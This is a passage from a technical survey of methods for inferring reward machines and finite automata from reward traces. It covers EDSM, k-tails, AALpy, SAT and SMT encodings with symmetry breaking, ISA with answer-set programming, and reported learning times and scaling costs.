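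On the original sample X, once c is red, merging o into the root scores 4, merging cc into c scores 2, and merging co into either red node scores 1. The merge itself always removes one node, so a score of 1 means that no rewards were compared. Muškardin and Burgstaller describe EDSM as having a stricter merging policy than RPNI. But in this implementation, the score only ranks the merges that pass the compatibility test, so a merge without any evidence comes late but still takes place. The order of the nodes breaks the tie between the two destinations for co.

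EDSM became known through Abbadingo One, a competition that opened in March 1997 with twelve problems, each to infer a DFA from given training data. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998) explain in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* that the aim was to encourage algorithms that could handle larger automata and sparser data. One of the two winning algorithms, by Rodney Price, orders merges by the evidence in their favour. The competition's website lists nine of the twelve problems as solved.

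Scores may be less informative for reward traces than for the competition's data. Most steps in a typical log earn 0, so two nodes can agree on a long series of rewards just because nonzero rewards are rare. The standard score counts every match equally, though a single matching 1 may be much better evidence that two states are the same than ten matching zeros.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) tested EDSM inside a reinforcement-learning loop. The agent collected traces, EDSM inferred a DFA for each type of reward, and the agent continued learning with the DFA's state as an extra feature. For comparison, they ran the same loop with L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning from queries. Their agents used either Q-learning or R-max, a method that builds a model of the environment and favours actions it has not yet tried enough.

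The simpler of the two environments was a set of levers with a reward for a sequence such as pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. L* did much better than EDSM here. An agent can easily test any sequence of pulls, so it can answer nearly every query. EDSM eventually found the right DFA, but often after a series of wrong ones, some with too many states.

The other environment was a 5 × 5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to pick, where actions often failed. Results there depended on the reward:

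- When picking fruit paid only after all stains were clean, R-max with EDSM approached the best policy after about 8 million steps. An agent with the correct automaton needed about 2 million. L* made no significant progress, because the agent could rarely produce the sequences it asked about.
- When picking fruit paid only after two moves to the right, L* led to the best policy, while EDSM remained stuck on an inferior one.

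When Gaon and Brafman ran EDSM on long traces, the resulting DFAs were too large, so they gradually shortened the traces towards the length of the shortest rewarded one. They kept at most a thousand unrewarded traces. If a DFA still had more than 20 states, they discarded it, halved the maximum length of the unrewarded traces and ran EDSM again, up to 20 times. The alphabet was probably part of the difficulty. Their automata read the agent's full state at every step instead of a few event labels, so traces rarely overlapped and EDSM had little evidence for scoring merges.

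In one experiment, Q-learning collected slightly more reward with an automaton inferred by EDSM than with the correct one. Gaon and Brafman explain that the inferred automata partly encoded where objects lay on that particular map. The extra states helped the agent on that map but were not part of the reward rule, so they would mislead someone reading the automaton to learn the rule. High reward is therefore weak evidence that merging has recovered the right machine.

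Gaon and Brafman also note that a wrong merge does more damage the earlier it happens. Neither RPNI nor EDSM undoes a merge once it has passed the test. Baumgartner and Verwer built an algorithm that does, for learning probabilistic automata from streaming data. They found the ability to correct earlier merges crucial for good results with standard scoring methods. With a fixed sample, no later traces can expose a mistake, so an algorithm would have to search through alternative merges.

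### k-tails

RPNI and EDSM merge two nodes unless doing so would contradict the data, whereas k-tails merges them only if their recorded futures match. The k-tails method builds on a classic description of the smallest DFA for a language. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, call a string z a distinguishing string for x and y if the language contains exactly one of xz and yz. If no such string exists, x and y are equivalent, and the smallest DFA has one state for each class of equivalent strings. For a reward machine, the corresponding test is whether some continuation earns different rewards after x and after y.

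A finite sample cannot show that no such continuation exists, since there are infinitely many. *On the Synthesis of Finite-State Machines from Samples of Their Behavior* (Biermann and Feldman, 1972) adapted the construction to finite data and added an adjustable parameter that trades the machine's accuracy against its complexity. In k-tails, this parameter is a length limit, k. The k-tail of a node is the set of all label sequences of length at most k that the tree contains below it, together with their rewards. All nodes with the same k-tail become one state.

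For X and k = 1, a node's tail consists of the labels and rewards on its outgoing edges. This gives four classes:

| Class | Nodes | Recorded next steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | root, o | c earns 0, o earns 0 |
| B | c | c earns 0, o earns 1 |
| C | oc, cc | o earns 1 |
| D | oo, co, oco, cco | none |

The resulting machine is nondeterministic. In class A, the label c leads to B from the root but to C from node o, and the label o leads to A from the root but to D from node o. Muškardin and Burgstaller warn of this possibility, which arises because the method ignores whatever lies beyond length k. Folding can restore determinism by merging B with C and A with D, which leaves the same two-state machine that RPNI found.

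The entry for what happens after a delivery is again unsupported, but it arises differently. Class D contains co, where the agent has just delivered coffee, and oo, where it has visited the office twice without coffee. The two share a class only because both traces end there. Folding then merges oo into A, which also puts co in A.

RPNI and k-tails treat missing data in opposite ways. Nodes c and cc both give reward 1 on o, but only c has an outgoing c edge in the sample. RPNI merges them because nothing in the sample contradicts the merge. With k = 1, k-tails treats the missing edge as a difference and separates them, and only the folding step merges them again. In a large log with uneven coverage, k-tails will therefore split a state whenever the agent tried different things on different visits to it.

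The choice of k changes the result considerably. For X, the outcomes are:

| k | Classes | Resulting machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | inconsistent, because o earns both 0 and 1 in the same state |
| 1 | 4 | nondeterministic; two states after folding |
| 2 or more | 5 | deterministic, but no generalisation |

At k = 0, no futures are compared, so all nodes look alike. At k = 2, the root and node o are in different classes, because the tree contains oo below the root but not below node o. The five classes are the root, o, c, the pair oc and cc, and the four nodes where traces end. The machine is deterministic without any folding. It reproduces the four traces and their beginnings but has no transition for anything else. A larger k changes nothing, since only the root has futures longer than two steps and it is already in its own class.

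A small k can also make a consistent machine impossible. Suppose an agent earns a reward on its third visit to the coffee machine, giving the trace (ccc, 001). With k = 1, the root and node c share a class, since the next c earns 0 from both. From this class, c leads both back to the class and to node cc. Folding would have to merge cc into the class, but it fails because the next c earns 1 from cc and 0 from the class. With k = 2, the root and node c are in separate classes, so this conflict does not occur. For a task with sparse rewards, k has to be large enough for the futures to reach the reward, but larger values also make the futures less likely to match.

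No published method for inferring reward machines appears to use k-tails. Muškardin and Burgstaller say it is mainly used in software model inference and reverse engineering, where long-term behaviour may matter less. K-tails is a less natural choice for reward machines because they must output exactly one reward after every history, and it may produce a machine that is nondeterministic or inconsistent.

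### Running the algorithms

In 2025, von Berg and Aichernig added a general red-blue implementation of state merging to the AALpy library that covers both RPNI and EDSM. For a reward machine, the user chooses Mealy outputs and deterministic transitions. The program runs RPNI unless the user supplies a scoring function, and the EDSM score takes only a few lines of Python. The same framework also supports merging by statistical test for noisy data.

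On the training data from the Abbadingo competition, AALpy's RPNI took about seven times as long as the one in LearnLib, a Java library. Von Berg and Aichernig attribute this mainly to Python and the generality of their code. AALpy is still fast enough for most purposes. On an ordinary laptop, it learned DFAs with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes. Among the alternatives, FlexFringe, which Gaon and Brafman used, needs a workaround for machines with outputs, and libalf, which Xu and colleagues used, no longer seems to be under active development.

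AALpy lets users add their own compatibility rules, an option that is especially useful for reward machines because it can prevent merges that the data allow but prior knowledge excludes. In a car-alarm example, von Berg and Aichernig prohibit merging two states if the car is locked in one and unlocked in the other. A similar rule for the coffee task could keep apart any two nodes that differ in whether the agent is carrying coffee, if the labels reveal this. Such a rule would have stopped RPNI from merging c into the root in the three-trace sample.

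The user can also change the order of the nodes. Running RPNI with several orders takes little compute, and any difference between the resulting machines reveals a decision that the traces did not settle. For X, however, both alphabetical orders produce a machine that returns to the root after a delivery, so agreement between runs does not prove that the data support a transition. AALpy can provide a more direct check by calling a user's function at each merge to record the score. For X, the merge of co into the root would have a score of 1, which identifies the one transition that no evidence supports.

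## Exact search with SAT, SMT and answer-set solvers

State merging shrinks a large machine until no further merge works, but a smaller machine may still exist. Exact search starts with a small number of states, uses a solver to check whether any machine of that size reproduces the traces, and adds a state each time none does. Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) report that faster computers and better SAT solvers have shifted research on minimal DFAs towards exact methods.

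### Colouring the prefix tree

When a machine replays the traces, every node of the prefix tree corresponds to the state that the machine is in at that point. Exact search looks for this correspondence without knowing the machine. If the states are colours, the task is to colour the nodes under two rules:

- Nodes of the same colour must earn the same reward on the same label, wherever the tree records one.
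- If two nodes of the same colour both have an edge for some label, these edges must lead to nodes of the same colour.

Under these rules, each pair of colour and label has at most one reward and one next colour, so the colouring defines a transition table. Entries that no trace uses can take any value. Conversely, replaying the traces on a consistent machine with n states gives a colouring of the tree with at most n colours. A consistent machine with n states therefore exists exactly when n colours are enough.

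The search starts with one colour, or with a known lower bound, and stops at the first number that works. The result is minimal because a SAT solver reports "unsatisfiable" only after excluding every possible assignment. Failure with n − 1 colours also excludes all smaller numbers, since a smaller machine could be padded with unused states. Xu and colleagues note that binary search over the number of states also works.

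The proof is only as reliable as the solver and the program that writes the formula. Many SAT solvers can record their reasoning in a file that a separate, much simpler program can check, which removes most of the doubt about the solver. This check would not detect an error in the formula.

### The Heule–Verwer encoding

The standard translation into logic comes from Heule and Verwer (2010), in *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers*. It is for DFAs, so the data consist of accepted and rejected strings. Let V be the set of nodes in the prefix tree and C the number of states allowed. The formula has three kinds of Boolean variables:

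- The colour variable x(v, i) is true if node v has colour i.
- The transition variable y(ℓ, i, j) is true if label ℓ leads from state i to state j.
- The acceptance variable z(i) is true if state i is accepting.

Ulyantsev and colleagues list nine types of clauses that connect these variables. In the table, p is the parent of node v, and ℓ in clauses 4 and 8 is the label on the edge from p to v.

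| | Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x(v, i) ⇒ z(i), for each accepted v | an accepted string ends in an accepting state |
| 2 | x(v, i) ⇒ ¬z(i), for each rejected v | a rejected string ends in a rejecting state |
| 3 | x(v, 1) ∨ … ∨ x(v, C) | every node has at least one colour |
| 4 | x(p, i) ∧ x(v, j) ⇒ y(ℓ, i, j) | the colours of a parent and child determine a transition |
| 5 | ¬y(ℓ, i, j) ∨ ¬y(ℓ, i, k), for j < k | a transition has at most one target |
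| 6 | ¬x(v, i) ∨ ¬x(v, j), for i < j | every node has at most one colour |
| 7 | y(ℓ, i, 1) ∨ … ∨ y(ℓ, i, C) | a transition has at least one target |
| 8 | y(ℓ, i, j) ∧ x(p, i) ⇒ x(v, j) | the parent's colour and the transition determine the child's colour |
| 9 | ¬x(v, i) ∨ ¬x(w, i), for conflicting v and w | nodes that cannot merge have different colours |

Clauses 1 to 5 are sufficient. If they leave a node with two colours, either colour will do, and if they leave a transition without a target, any target will do. The other four types of clause are redundant, but they give the solver additional information about the problem, as Heule and Verwer explain in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*. Clause 8, for example, lets the solver colour a child as soon as it has fixed the parent's colour and the transition.

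Ulyantsev and colleagues give the size of the formula as O(C²|V|) clauses. Most of these come from clause types 4 and 8, each of which needs C² copies for every edge of the tree. With ten states and a tree of 10,000 nodes, the two types produce about two million clauses, which a modern solver can handle. Without the transition variables, the formula would need clauses for every pair of edges with the same label, and it would grow with the square of the tree's size.

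Clause 9 can exceed this estimate. It needs C copies for every conflicting pair of nodes, and a tree of 10,000 nodes has about fifty million pairs. The clause is redundant, so a user can drop some or all of its copies without changing the answer.

### A lower bound from conflicting nodes

Two nodes conflict if merging them, with all the folding that follows, leads to a contradiction. Ulyantsev and colleagues call the graph that joins every conflicting pair the consistency graph. A clique in this graph is a set of nodes that all conflict with one another, so each needs its own colour. If a clique has seven nodes, a consistent machine needs at least seven states, and the search can start there.

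Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so Heule and Verwer use a fast greedy method to find a large one. A clique smaller than the largest still gives a valid lower bound, but the search has to start with fewer states.

The machine may need more states than there are nodes in the largest clique. Suppose five nodes form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. The largest clique has two nodes, but the machine needs at least three states because two colours cannot alternate around a ring of five. The solver has to rule out two states by search.

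### Replacing acceptance with rewards

A reward machine attaches outputs to transitions, so the acceptance variable z(i) gives way to an output variable z(ℓ, i, r), which is true if state i outputs reward r on label ℓ. Three new types of clauses replace clauses 1 and 2:

- x(p, i) ⇒ z(ℓ, i, r), for each edge of the tree that leaves node p with label ℓ and reward r. The machine must output the recorded reward.
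- ¬z(ℓ, i, r) ∨ ¬z(ℓ, i, r′), for r ≠ r′. An entry in the table has at most one reward.
- z(ℓ, i, r₁) ∨ … ∨ z(ℓ, i, rₘ), where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards that occur in the sample. Every entry has a reward.

The other clauses stay the same, except that a conflict now means that rewards differ. Xu and colleagues require such a formula to be satisfiable exactly when a consistent machine with k states exists. They also require a satisfying assignment to contain enough information to build the machine. The transition and output variables provide this information, since together they encode the machine's table.

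### The four traces as a formula

One state is not enough for the sample X, since o earns both 0 and 1.

The consistency graph leads to the same conclusion without a solver. The reward on label o is 0 at the root and node o, and 1 at nodes c, cc and oc. Each node in the first group conflicts with each node in the second, giving six conflicting pairs. There are no conflicts within either group, and the four nodes where traces end have no conflicts at all. The largest clique therefore has two nodes, so the search can start with two states.

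The formula for two states has 18 colour variables (nine nodes times two colours), 8 transition variables (two labels, two starting states and two targets) and 8 output variables (two labels, two states and two rewards). With all the redundant clauses, and one more that gives the root colour 1, it has 127 clauses. Nearly everything follows from them by direct deduction:

1. The root has colour 1 and earns 0 on o, so state 1 outputs 0 on o.
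2. Nodes c, cc and oc earn 1 on o. They cannot have colour 1, so they have colour 2, and state 2 outputs 1 on o.
3. Node o earns 0 on o. It cannot have colour 2, so it has colour 1.
4. The edge from the root to node o shows that o leads from state 1 back to state 1, which gives oo colour 1 as well. The edges into c and cc show that c leads to state 2 from either state.
5. Every c edge in the tree earns 0, so both states output 0 on c.
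6. The edges into co, oco and cco all leave state 2 on the label o. These three nodes must have the same colour, but it can be either 1 or 2.

The formula therefore has exactly two solutions. In one, the three delivery nodes have colour 1, and the machine returns to "no coffee yet" after a delivery. In the other, they have colour 2, and the machine stays in "has coffee". Without the clause that fixes the root's colour, there would be four solutions, because each machine would appear again with its state numbers swapped.

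Exact search also finds a two-state machine for the smaller sample (c, 0), (oo, 00) and (oco, 001), where merging c into the root first led RPNI to a machine with three states. The order of the labels doesn't affect the number of states the solver finds, because it considers all nodes together and can revise any colour until the whole tree fits.

Heule and Verwer shrank the problem by merging a few nodes with several steps of EDSM before calling the solver, and a version of their method won StaMInA, a competition in inferring state machines. But the solver can then prove only that no smaller machine exists given those merges. On the three-trace sample, if c had already been merged into the root, the solver would correctly report that two states are not enough given that merge. Ulyantsev and colleagues leave out the merging step for this reason.

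### Adding prior knowledge

An exact method can encode further requirements as extra clauses. For example, the clause y(ℓ, i, j) ⇒ y(ℓ, j, j) requires that a label leading into a state not lead out of it, which is useful for compressed traces. A companion clause, y(ℓ, i, j) ⇒ z(ℓ, j, 0), requires that a repeated label earn zero reward.

Adding both rules to the formula for X leaves only the machine that requires fresh coffee after each delivery, the same result as for the compressed traces.

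When rules are added, the solver's guarantee covers only machines that satisfy them. If a rule is wrong for the task, the solver may rule out a size even though a machine of that size fits the traces. Running the search with and without the rule shows whether it changes the number of states.

### Numbering the states

State numbers are arbitrary, so the formula can represent the same n-state machine under n! numberings. Fixing the initial state as number 1 still leaves (n − 1)!, which is 362,880 for ten states. These duplicates matter most when no solution exists, because the solver may have to rule out the same machine under many numberings. Proving a machine minimal requires showing that no smaller machine fits the traces, unless a lower bound already equals its size.

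Heule and Verwer reduce the repetition by giving each node of the clique a fixed colour in advance. If the clique has k nodes, this leaves (n − k)! numberings. Ulyantsev and colleagues instead add clauses that allow only one numbering per machine, based on breadth-first search. The rule works like this:

1. The initial state is number 1.
2. Take the states in the order of their numbers. For each one, follow its transitions in the alphabetical order of their labels.
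3. Whenever a transition leads to a state without a number, give that state the next free number.

The encoding expresses this as clauses by defining the parent of state j as the lowest-numbered state with a transition to j. Every state except the initial one must have a lower-numbered parent. Parent numbers must never decrease from one state to the next, so if state 5 has parent 3, state 6 cannot have parent 2. If two consecutive states share a parent, the one with the alphabetically earlier label comes first. These conditions add O(C³ + C²L²) clauses, where L is the number of labels, regardless of the number of traces.

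For example, in the three-state machine that RPNI found on the small sample, the root leads to state o on the label o, and state o leads to state oc on the label c. Breadth-first search numbers the root 1, o 2 and oc 3. The clause about parents forbids swapping the numbers of o and oc, because the only transition into state 2 from another state would then come from state 3.

In experiments on randomly generated DFAs with two labels, Ulyantsev and colleagues compared fixing the clique's colours against breadth-first numbering and a similar depth-first rule. They ran 100 instances of each size, with 50 strings per state of the target DFA. The table gives average times in seconds, and a dash means the method solved fewer than half of the instances within an hour.

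| States | Clique | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 158.2 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| 13 | 1,146.3 | 200.5 | 196.3 |
| 16 | – | 824.7 | 560.4 |
| 19 | – | 2,294.1 | 778.9 |
| 20 | – | – | 903.1 |

Breadth-first numbering is twice as fast as the clique method at ten states and almost six times as fast at thirteen. All three methods ran without preliminary merging, so the table compares ways of breaking symmetry and does not show how fast the complete system of Heule and Verwer is.

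A separate experiment, on a variant of the encoding for noisy data, measured how long the solver takes to prove that no machine of a given size exists. The strings came from six-state DFAs, with 1% of the accept/reject labels flipped, and the solver had to rule out every five-state DFA. This took 11.6 seconds on average with breadth-first numbering and 257.1 seconds without symmetry breaking. At the next size up, the solver mostly ran out of time without symmetry breaking.

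A user cannot both fix the clique's colours and impose breadth-first numbering, because the two may assign different numbers to the same state. The clique's size still gives a lower bound on the number of states, and Ulyantsev and colleagues start their search from it.

### Listing every minimal machine

A solver stops at the first solution it finds. For X, it would return one of the two coffee machines without indicating that the other exists. To find the rest, one adds a blocking clause that excludes the solution just found and runs the solver again, repeating this until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. If y₁ to yₘ are the transition variables that are true in the solution just found, the blocking clause is ¬y₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬yₘ, which requires at least one transition to change.

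Blocking the transitions is also enough for a reward machine if every entry that no trace uses has a fixed default reward. Once the transitions are known, replaying the traces determines all the other rewards.

Breadth-first numbering is essential here because the solver would otherwise return the same machine under each of its possible numberings, and each copy would need its own blocking clause.

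Unused transitions can also add many machines to the solver's list. If no trace reads c in some state, the transition for c can lead anywhere, and each choice counts as a different machine. Ulyantsev and colleagues therefore add clauses that turn every unused transition into a self-loop. In the three-trace sample, no trace contains two coffees in a row, so the transition for c in the "has coffee" state is unused. The added clauses reduce the number of transition tables the solver lists from four to two. These self-loops are a convention and were not inferred from the traces.

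The rule does not resolve the tie in X. The transition after a delivery is in use because three traces end with it, though none of them shows what follows. Both machines therefore stay on the list. Comparing them entry by entry shows which part of the table the traces do not determine, which a single run of RPNI cannot show.

Checking whether a minimal machine is unique takes one more solver run, with a clause added to block the machine already found. If the resulting formula is unsatisfiable, no other machine of that size fits the traces, except those that differ only in unused entries.

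Ties turned out to be common in the experiments of Ulyantsev and colleagues, especially with little data. Among 100 samples generated from twelve-state DFAs, the number with more than one minimal DFA was:

- 100 when each sample had 60 strings,
- 52 when each had 120,
- 8 when each had 300.

Smaller DFAs showed the same pattern. With five states and 25 strings, 79 of 100 samples had several minimal DFAs. The proportions may differ for reward machines, because these samples used random strings labeled only at the end, while reward traces record an output at every step.

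Listing all solutions is much faster if the solver keeps what it has learned between runs. For the twelve-state DFAs with 60 strings, an incremental solver, which accepts new clauses without starting over, took 62.9 seconds on average, while restarting the solver after every solution took 2,051.2 seconds. A hand-written backtracking search without a SAT solver was faster on the smallest problems but timed out on most problems by ten states.

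### What SMT solvers add

The Boolean encoding needs a separate variable for every combination of label, state and reward. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can work directly with integers, real numbers and functions, so its encoding of the same problem is much shorter. Wieczorek, Strąk and colleagues take this approach to finding minimum-state DFAs in *Exact Searching for the Smallest Deterministic Automaton*.

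For a reward machine, an integer s(v) between 0 and n − 1 gives the state of each node v. The transition function δ and the output function σ appear as uninterpreted functions, meaning that the solver assumes nothing about them except that equal inputs give equal outputs. Each edge of the tree, from node p to node v with label ℓ and reward r, then contributes two equations:

- δ(s(p), ℓ) = s(v)
- σ(s(p), ℓ) = r

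For X, this gives sixteen equations, two for each of the eight edges, plus the limits on s(v). Clauses 3 to 8 of the Boolean encoding are unnecessary here because a function has exactly one value for each input. With one state, s(v) is 0 for every node, and the equations include both σ(0, o) = 0 and σ(0, o) = 1. No function satisfies both, so the solver reports a contradiction. With two states, it finds the same two machines as before.

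The numerical outputs suit reward machines because σ can take any real value, whereas a Boolean table would need a hundred output variables per entry for a log with a hundred different rewards. Arithmetic also makes it easy to loosen the conditions, for instance by requiring the output to be within 0.1 of the recorded reward, which can help with noisy data.

SMT makes the problem easier to express and extend, but the underlying combinatorial search is the same. The solver must still choose one of n states for every node, the user must still raise n step by step, and state numbers remain interchangeable unless extra constraints fix them.

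### Formulas on the edges

All the encodings so far treat each label as a single symbol, which becomes awkward when many events can occur together. The office gridworld has eight events, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labels, and a complete transition table needs 256 entries per state. Most of these labels would never appear in the traces.

ISA, the method presented in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, puts logical formulas on the edges instead. Its automaton for the full coffee task has an initial state, a "has coffee" state, an accepting state and a rejecting state, with five edges:

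- From the initial state to "has coffee": coffee and not office.
- From the initial state to accepting: coffee and office, in case both are in the same cell.
- From the initial state to rejecting: decoration and not coffee.
- From "has coffee" to accepting: office.
- From "has coffee" to rejecting: decoration and not office.

If none of the formulas on a state's outgoing edges holds, the automaton stays in that state. A formula can cover labels that never appear in the traces. If the agent finds coffee and mail in the same cell for the first time, "coffee and not office" still applies, whereas the traces would give no evidence for a table's {coffee, mail} entry.

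When edges are labeled with formulas, two formulas can hold at once and lead to different states, which cannot happen with a transition table. ISA prevents this by requiring that, for any two edges from one state to different states, some event appears positively in one formula and negated in the other. Many of the "not" terms in the coffee automaton, such as "not office", exist only to satisfy this requirement and are not part of the task the designers intended.

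### Learning with answer sets

ISA uses answer-set programming, a logic language in which the user writes rules and a solver computes the sets of facts that satisfy them. The ILASP system does the reverse, searching for rules that explain given examples. In ISA, the examples are traces with verdicts (goal, dead-end or incomplete), and the unknown rules are the automaton's edges.

The user supplies general rules for how any automaton reads a trace. Under one rule, an automaton in state X at step t moves to state Y at step t + 1 if an edge from X to Y applies at step t. Other rules classify a trace as accepted if it ends in the accepting state and as rejected if it ends in the rejecting state. ILASP then selects edges and conditions from a list of candidates so that the automaton's result for every trace matches that trace's label.

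ILASP must find a suitable subset of the candidates. For each possible edge, these are the edge itself and two conditions per event, one requiring the event and one forbidding it. With eight events and a single edge between any two states, there are 102 candidates for an automaton with four states and 340 for one with six.

The search starts with only the initial, accepting and rejecting states, leaving out the rejecting state if there are no dead-end traces. If no subset works, ISA adds a state and tries again, as in the SAT search. Among automata with the same number of states, ILASP also picks one with the fewest edges and conditions, a criterion the SAT encoding lacks.

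If X had verdicts instead of rewards, ISA would first try two states and return the coffee-only automaton. If the sample also contains c as an incomplete trace, ISA needs a third state. The automaton then moves from the initial state to the new state on c, and from there to the accepting state on o. In this format the automaton can never leave the accepting state, so it does not have to specify what happens after a delivery.

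On these traces, "not o" would work just as well as "c" on the edge from the initial state. In their experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues exclude formulas that contain only negated events, which leaves "c".

### How many edges between two states

ISA guarantees the fewest states only for a given value of κ, the maximum number of edges from one state to another. Each edge carries a conjunction, such as "coffee and not office", so expressing "or" takes several edges. In an example from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the agent must fetch coffee or mail and then go to the office. The smallest automaton for this task has four states if κ = 2 but five if κ = 1, because coffee and mail then need separate states.

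With κ = 1, ISA cannot express some tasks. For example, a task that is complete once either coffee or mail is seen needs two edges from the initial state to the accepting state, and adding states cannot replace them. A transition table does not have this limit because every label has its own entry.

Raising κ to be safe makes learning much slower. For the coffee and mail task, increasing it from 1 to 2 raised the average learning time from 18.9 to 2,252.7 seconds, and only 15 of 20 runs finished. For the task of visiting four locations in order, only one run finished.

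### Learning times and the ban on cycles

In 2020, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested ISA in a reinforcement-learning loop that called ILASP again whenever a new trace contradicted the current automaton. The times below are totals for all ILASP calls in a run, averaged over the runs that finished. Each call had a two-hour limit. All these experiments used compressed traces, κ = 1 and a ban on cycles.

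| Task | States | Seconds | Traces at the end | Timeouts in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office: coffee | 4 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Office: coffee and mail | 6 | 18.9 | 29.0 | 0 |
| Office: four locations in order | 6 | 163.2 | 54.9 | 0 |
| Crafting: plank | 3 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Crafting: gold | 6 | 60.7 | 30.6 | 0 |
| Crafting: bed | 7 | 2,140.4 | 37.1 | 5 |
| Crafting: axe | 7 | 2,990.3 | 46.6 | 4 |
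| Crafting: gem | 8 | 6,179.4 | 116.8 | 9 |

The samples were tiny, and even for the gem task, the final automaton came from about 117 traces with an average of five labels each. The crafting tasks took about a minute with six states and more than half an hour with seven. The averages leave out runs that timed out, so they understate the difficulty of the hardest tasks.

The time taken depends on more than the number of states. The task of collecting coffee and mail and the task of visiting four locations both need six states, but visiting four locations took almost nine times as long. It also needed nearly twice as many traces, mostly incomplete ones that ruled out wrong explanations.

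Banning cycles prevents the automaton from returning to a state it has left, but it can still stay in a state for any number of steps. This suits tasks in which progress is permanent. Allowing cycles raised the learning time from 18.9 to 774.7 seconds for the coffee and mail task, and from 163.2 to 1,961.7 seconds for the four-locations task.

The ban on cycles fails on tasks where the agent can lose progress. In the variant where the agent drops its coffee when it steps on a decoration, the natural automaton returns to its initial state after a drop. An automaton without cycles instead needs new states for each time the agent drops the coffee and fetches it again, up to the largest number of drops in any trace. ISA learned this task in 0.6 seconds with cycles allowed, but with the ban it found an automaton in only 10 of 20 runs, and in only 2 of 20 when the agent also had to collect mail.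 An automaton without cycles would fit the recorded traces but fail on a new trace with more drops. The ban would also exclude the two-state coffee machine for X, which has a cycle because it returns to v₀ after a delivery.

ISA also uses breadth-first numbering, with one addition. Because its edges carry formulas instead of single labels, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had to define an order on sets of conditions before they could say which edge comes first. They proved that each automaton then has exactly one valid numbering. The effect on average learning times, in seconds, was considerable:

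| Task | Cycles | Without symmetry breaking | With symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail | banned | 277.4 | 18.9 |
| Four locations | banned | 1,070.0 | 163.2 |
| Coffee and mail | allowed | 4,204.3 | 774.7 |
| Four locations | allowed | 3,293.5 | 1,961.7 |

Times varied widely between runs, particularly for the four locations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Two runs timed out, both without symmetry breaking and with cycles allowed.

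Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggested building large automata from small ones that call each other, since small automata are quick to learn. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* took up this idea in 2022.

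## How running time grows, and which method to choose

The running time of an inference depends on the number of nodes in the prefix tree (N), the number of states in the machine (n), the number of distinct labels (L) and the number of distinct reward values (R). Both merging and exact search can handle a lot of data, but each extra state can multiply the running time of exact search, while it adds little to the running time of merging.

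### What merging costs

The textbook version of RPNI, for which Guha and colleagues give pseudocode, tests every pair of prefixes in order, so the number of tests grows with the square of the tree's size.

The red-blue framework needs far fewer merge tests. A red node has at most one outgoing edge per label, and the algorithm settles each edge once, by either merging the blue node at its end or promoting it. A finished machine with n states and L labels has at most nL edges, and RPNI compares each blue node with at most n red ones, so it makes at most n²L tests, however many traces there are. For X, which has two states and two labels, the limit is eight tests, and the run made five.

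Running time depends on the amount of data because a single test may fold the whole subtree below the blue node, which can take up to N steps. EDSM needs more tests, up to n³L², because it scores every red-blue pair before each merge. The number of reward values doesn't affect running time, since comparing two rewards always takes one step.

In these bounds, n is the size of the machine that merging returns. If the data are sparse and the algorithm promotes hundreds of nodes, the running time rises accordingly, even if a ten-state machine would have fit the data.

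Memory can also run out, since standard implementations load the whole log. *Learning State Machines via Efficient Hashing of Future Traces* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2022) presents a streaming version that keeps only the red nodes, the blue nodes and one further layer, and summarises everything below them in small tables of counts. This cut memory use on one test problem from 2 gigabytes to 57 megabytes. Running all 48 problems took under 40 seconds instead of 258, but the average prediction error rose from 0.63 to 2.29. The method learns probabilistic automata and merges by statistical test, so it would not guarantee that a reward machine reproduces every trace.

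### What exact search costs

The table compares the methods on a tree of 10,000 nodes with two labels and two reward values. The clause count leaves out symmetry breaking and the optional clauses for conflicting nodes.

| | 5 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| RPNI: merge tests, at most | 50 | 800 |
| EDSM: merge tests, at most | 500 | 32,000 |
| SAT: colour variables | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| SAT: clauses | 660,000 | 10.1 million |
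| Possible machines, ignoring state numbers | 4 × 10⁸ | 10⁴⁷ |

Going from 5 to 20 states makes the formula about fifteen times longer, which is still manageable, but it multiplies the number of possible machines by more than 10³⁸. A solver can rule out a vast number of these machines with a single deduction, but there is no guarantee that it will rule out enough of them to keep the running time manageable as the number of states grows.

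Extra traces lengthen the formula in proportion to the nodes they add, but they can make the search easier by ruling out more colourings. When Ulyantsev and colleagues listed all minimal DFAs for samples from twelve-state automata, the average time was 62.9 seconds with 60 strings, 13.3 with 120 and 26.2 with 300. The initial drop was partly because there were fewer minimal DFAs to list.

The number of labels matters mainly if the formula includes a label for every possible combination of events. In the 20-state example, the office gridworld's 256 labels would add about a million clauses to ensure that each transition has a single target. Breadth-first numbering would add another twelve million, because some of its clauses compare every pair of labels. If only 20 of the 256 labels occur in the traces, the formula can leave out the rest, and breadth-first numbering then adds only about 70,000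 clauses.

Additional reward values add relatively few clauses. Going from two values to a hundred adds about 200,000 clauses to the 20-state formula. Varied rewards may even speed up the search, since two nodes with different rewards on the same label cannot share a state.

### Why the last proof is slow

A solver needs only one working assignment to find a machine with n states, and it may find one early, but it has to rule out every assignment to prove that n − 1 states are too few.

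In an experiment on noisy data by Ulyantsev and colleagues, such a proof took an average of 11.6 seconds for five states, 110.1 for six and 995.3 for seven with breadth-first numbering, so each extra state multiplied the time by about nine. Clean data should be easier, because the solver does not also have to consider which verdicts might be wrong.

A solver can take a long time to prove even an obvious impossibility. If ten nodes all conflict with one another, nine colours are too few by the pigeonhole principle. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, needs exponentially many steps to prove this principle. Starting the search at the size of a known clique avoids this case, but it does not help with sizes between the clique and the true minimum, where the contradiction is spread over many nodes.

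### Compressing the prefix tree

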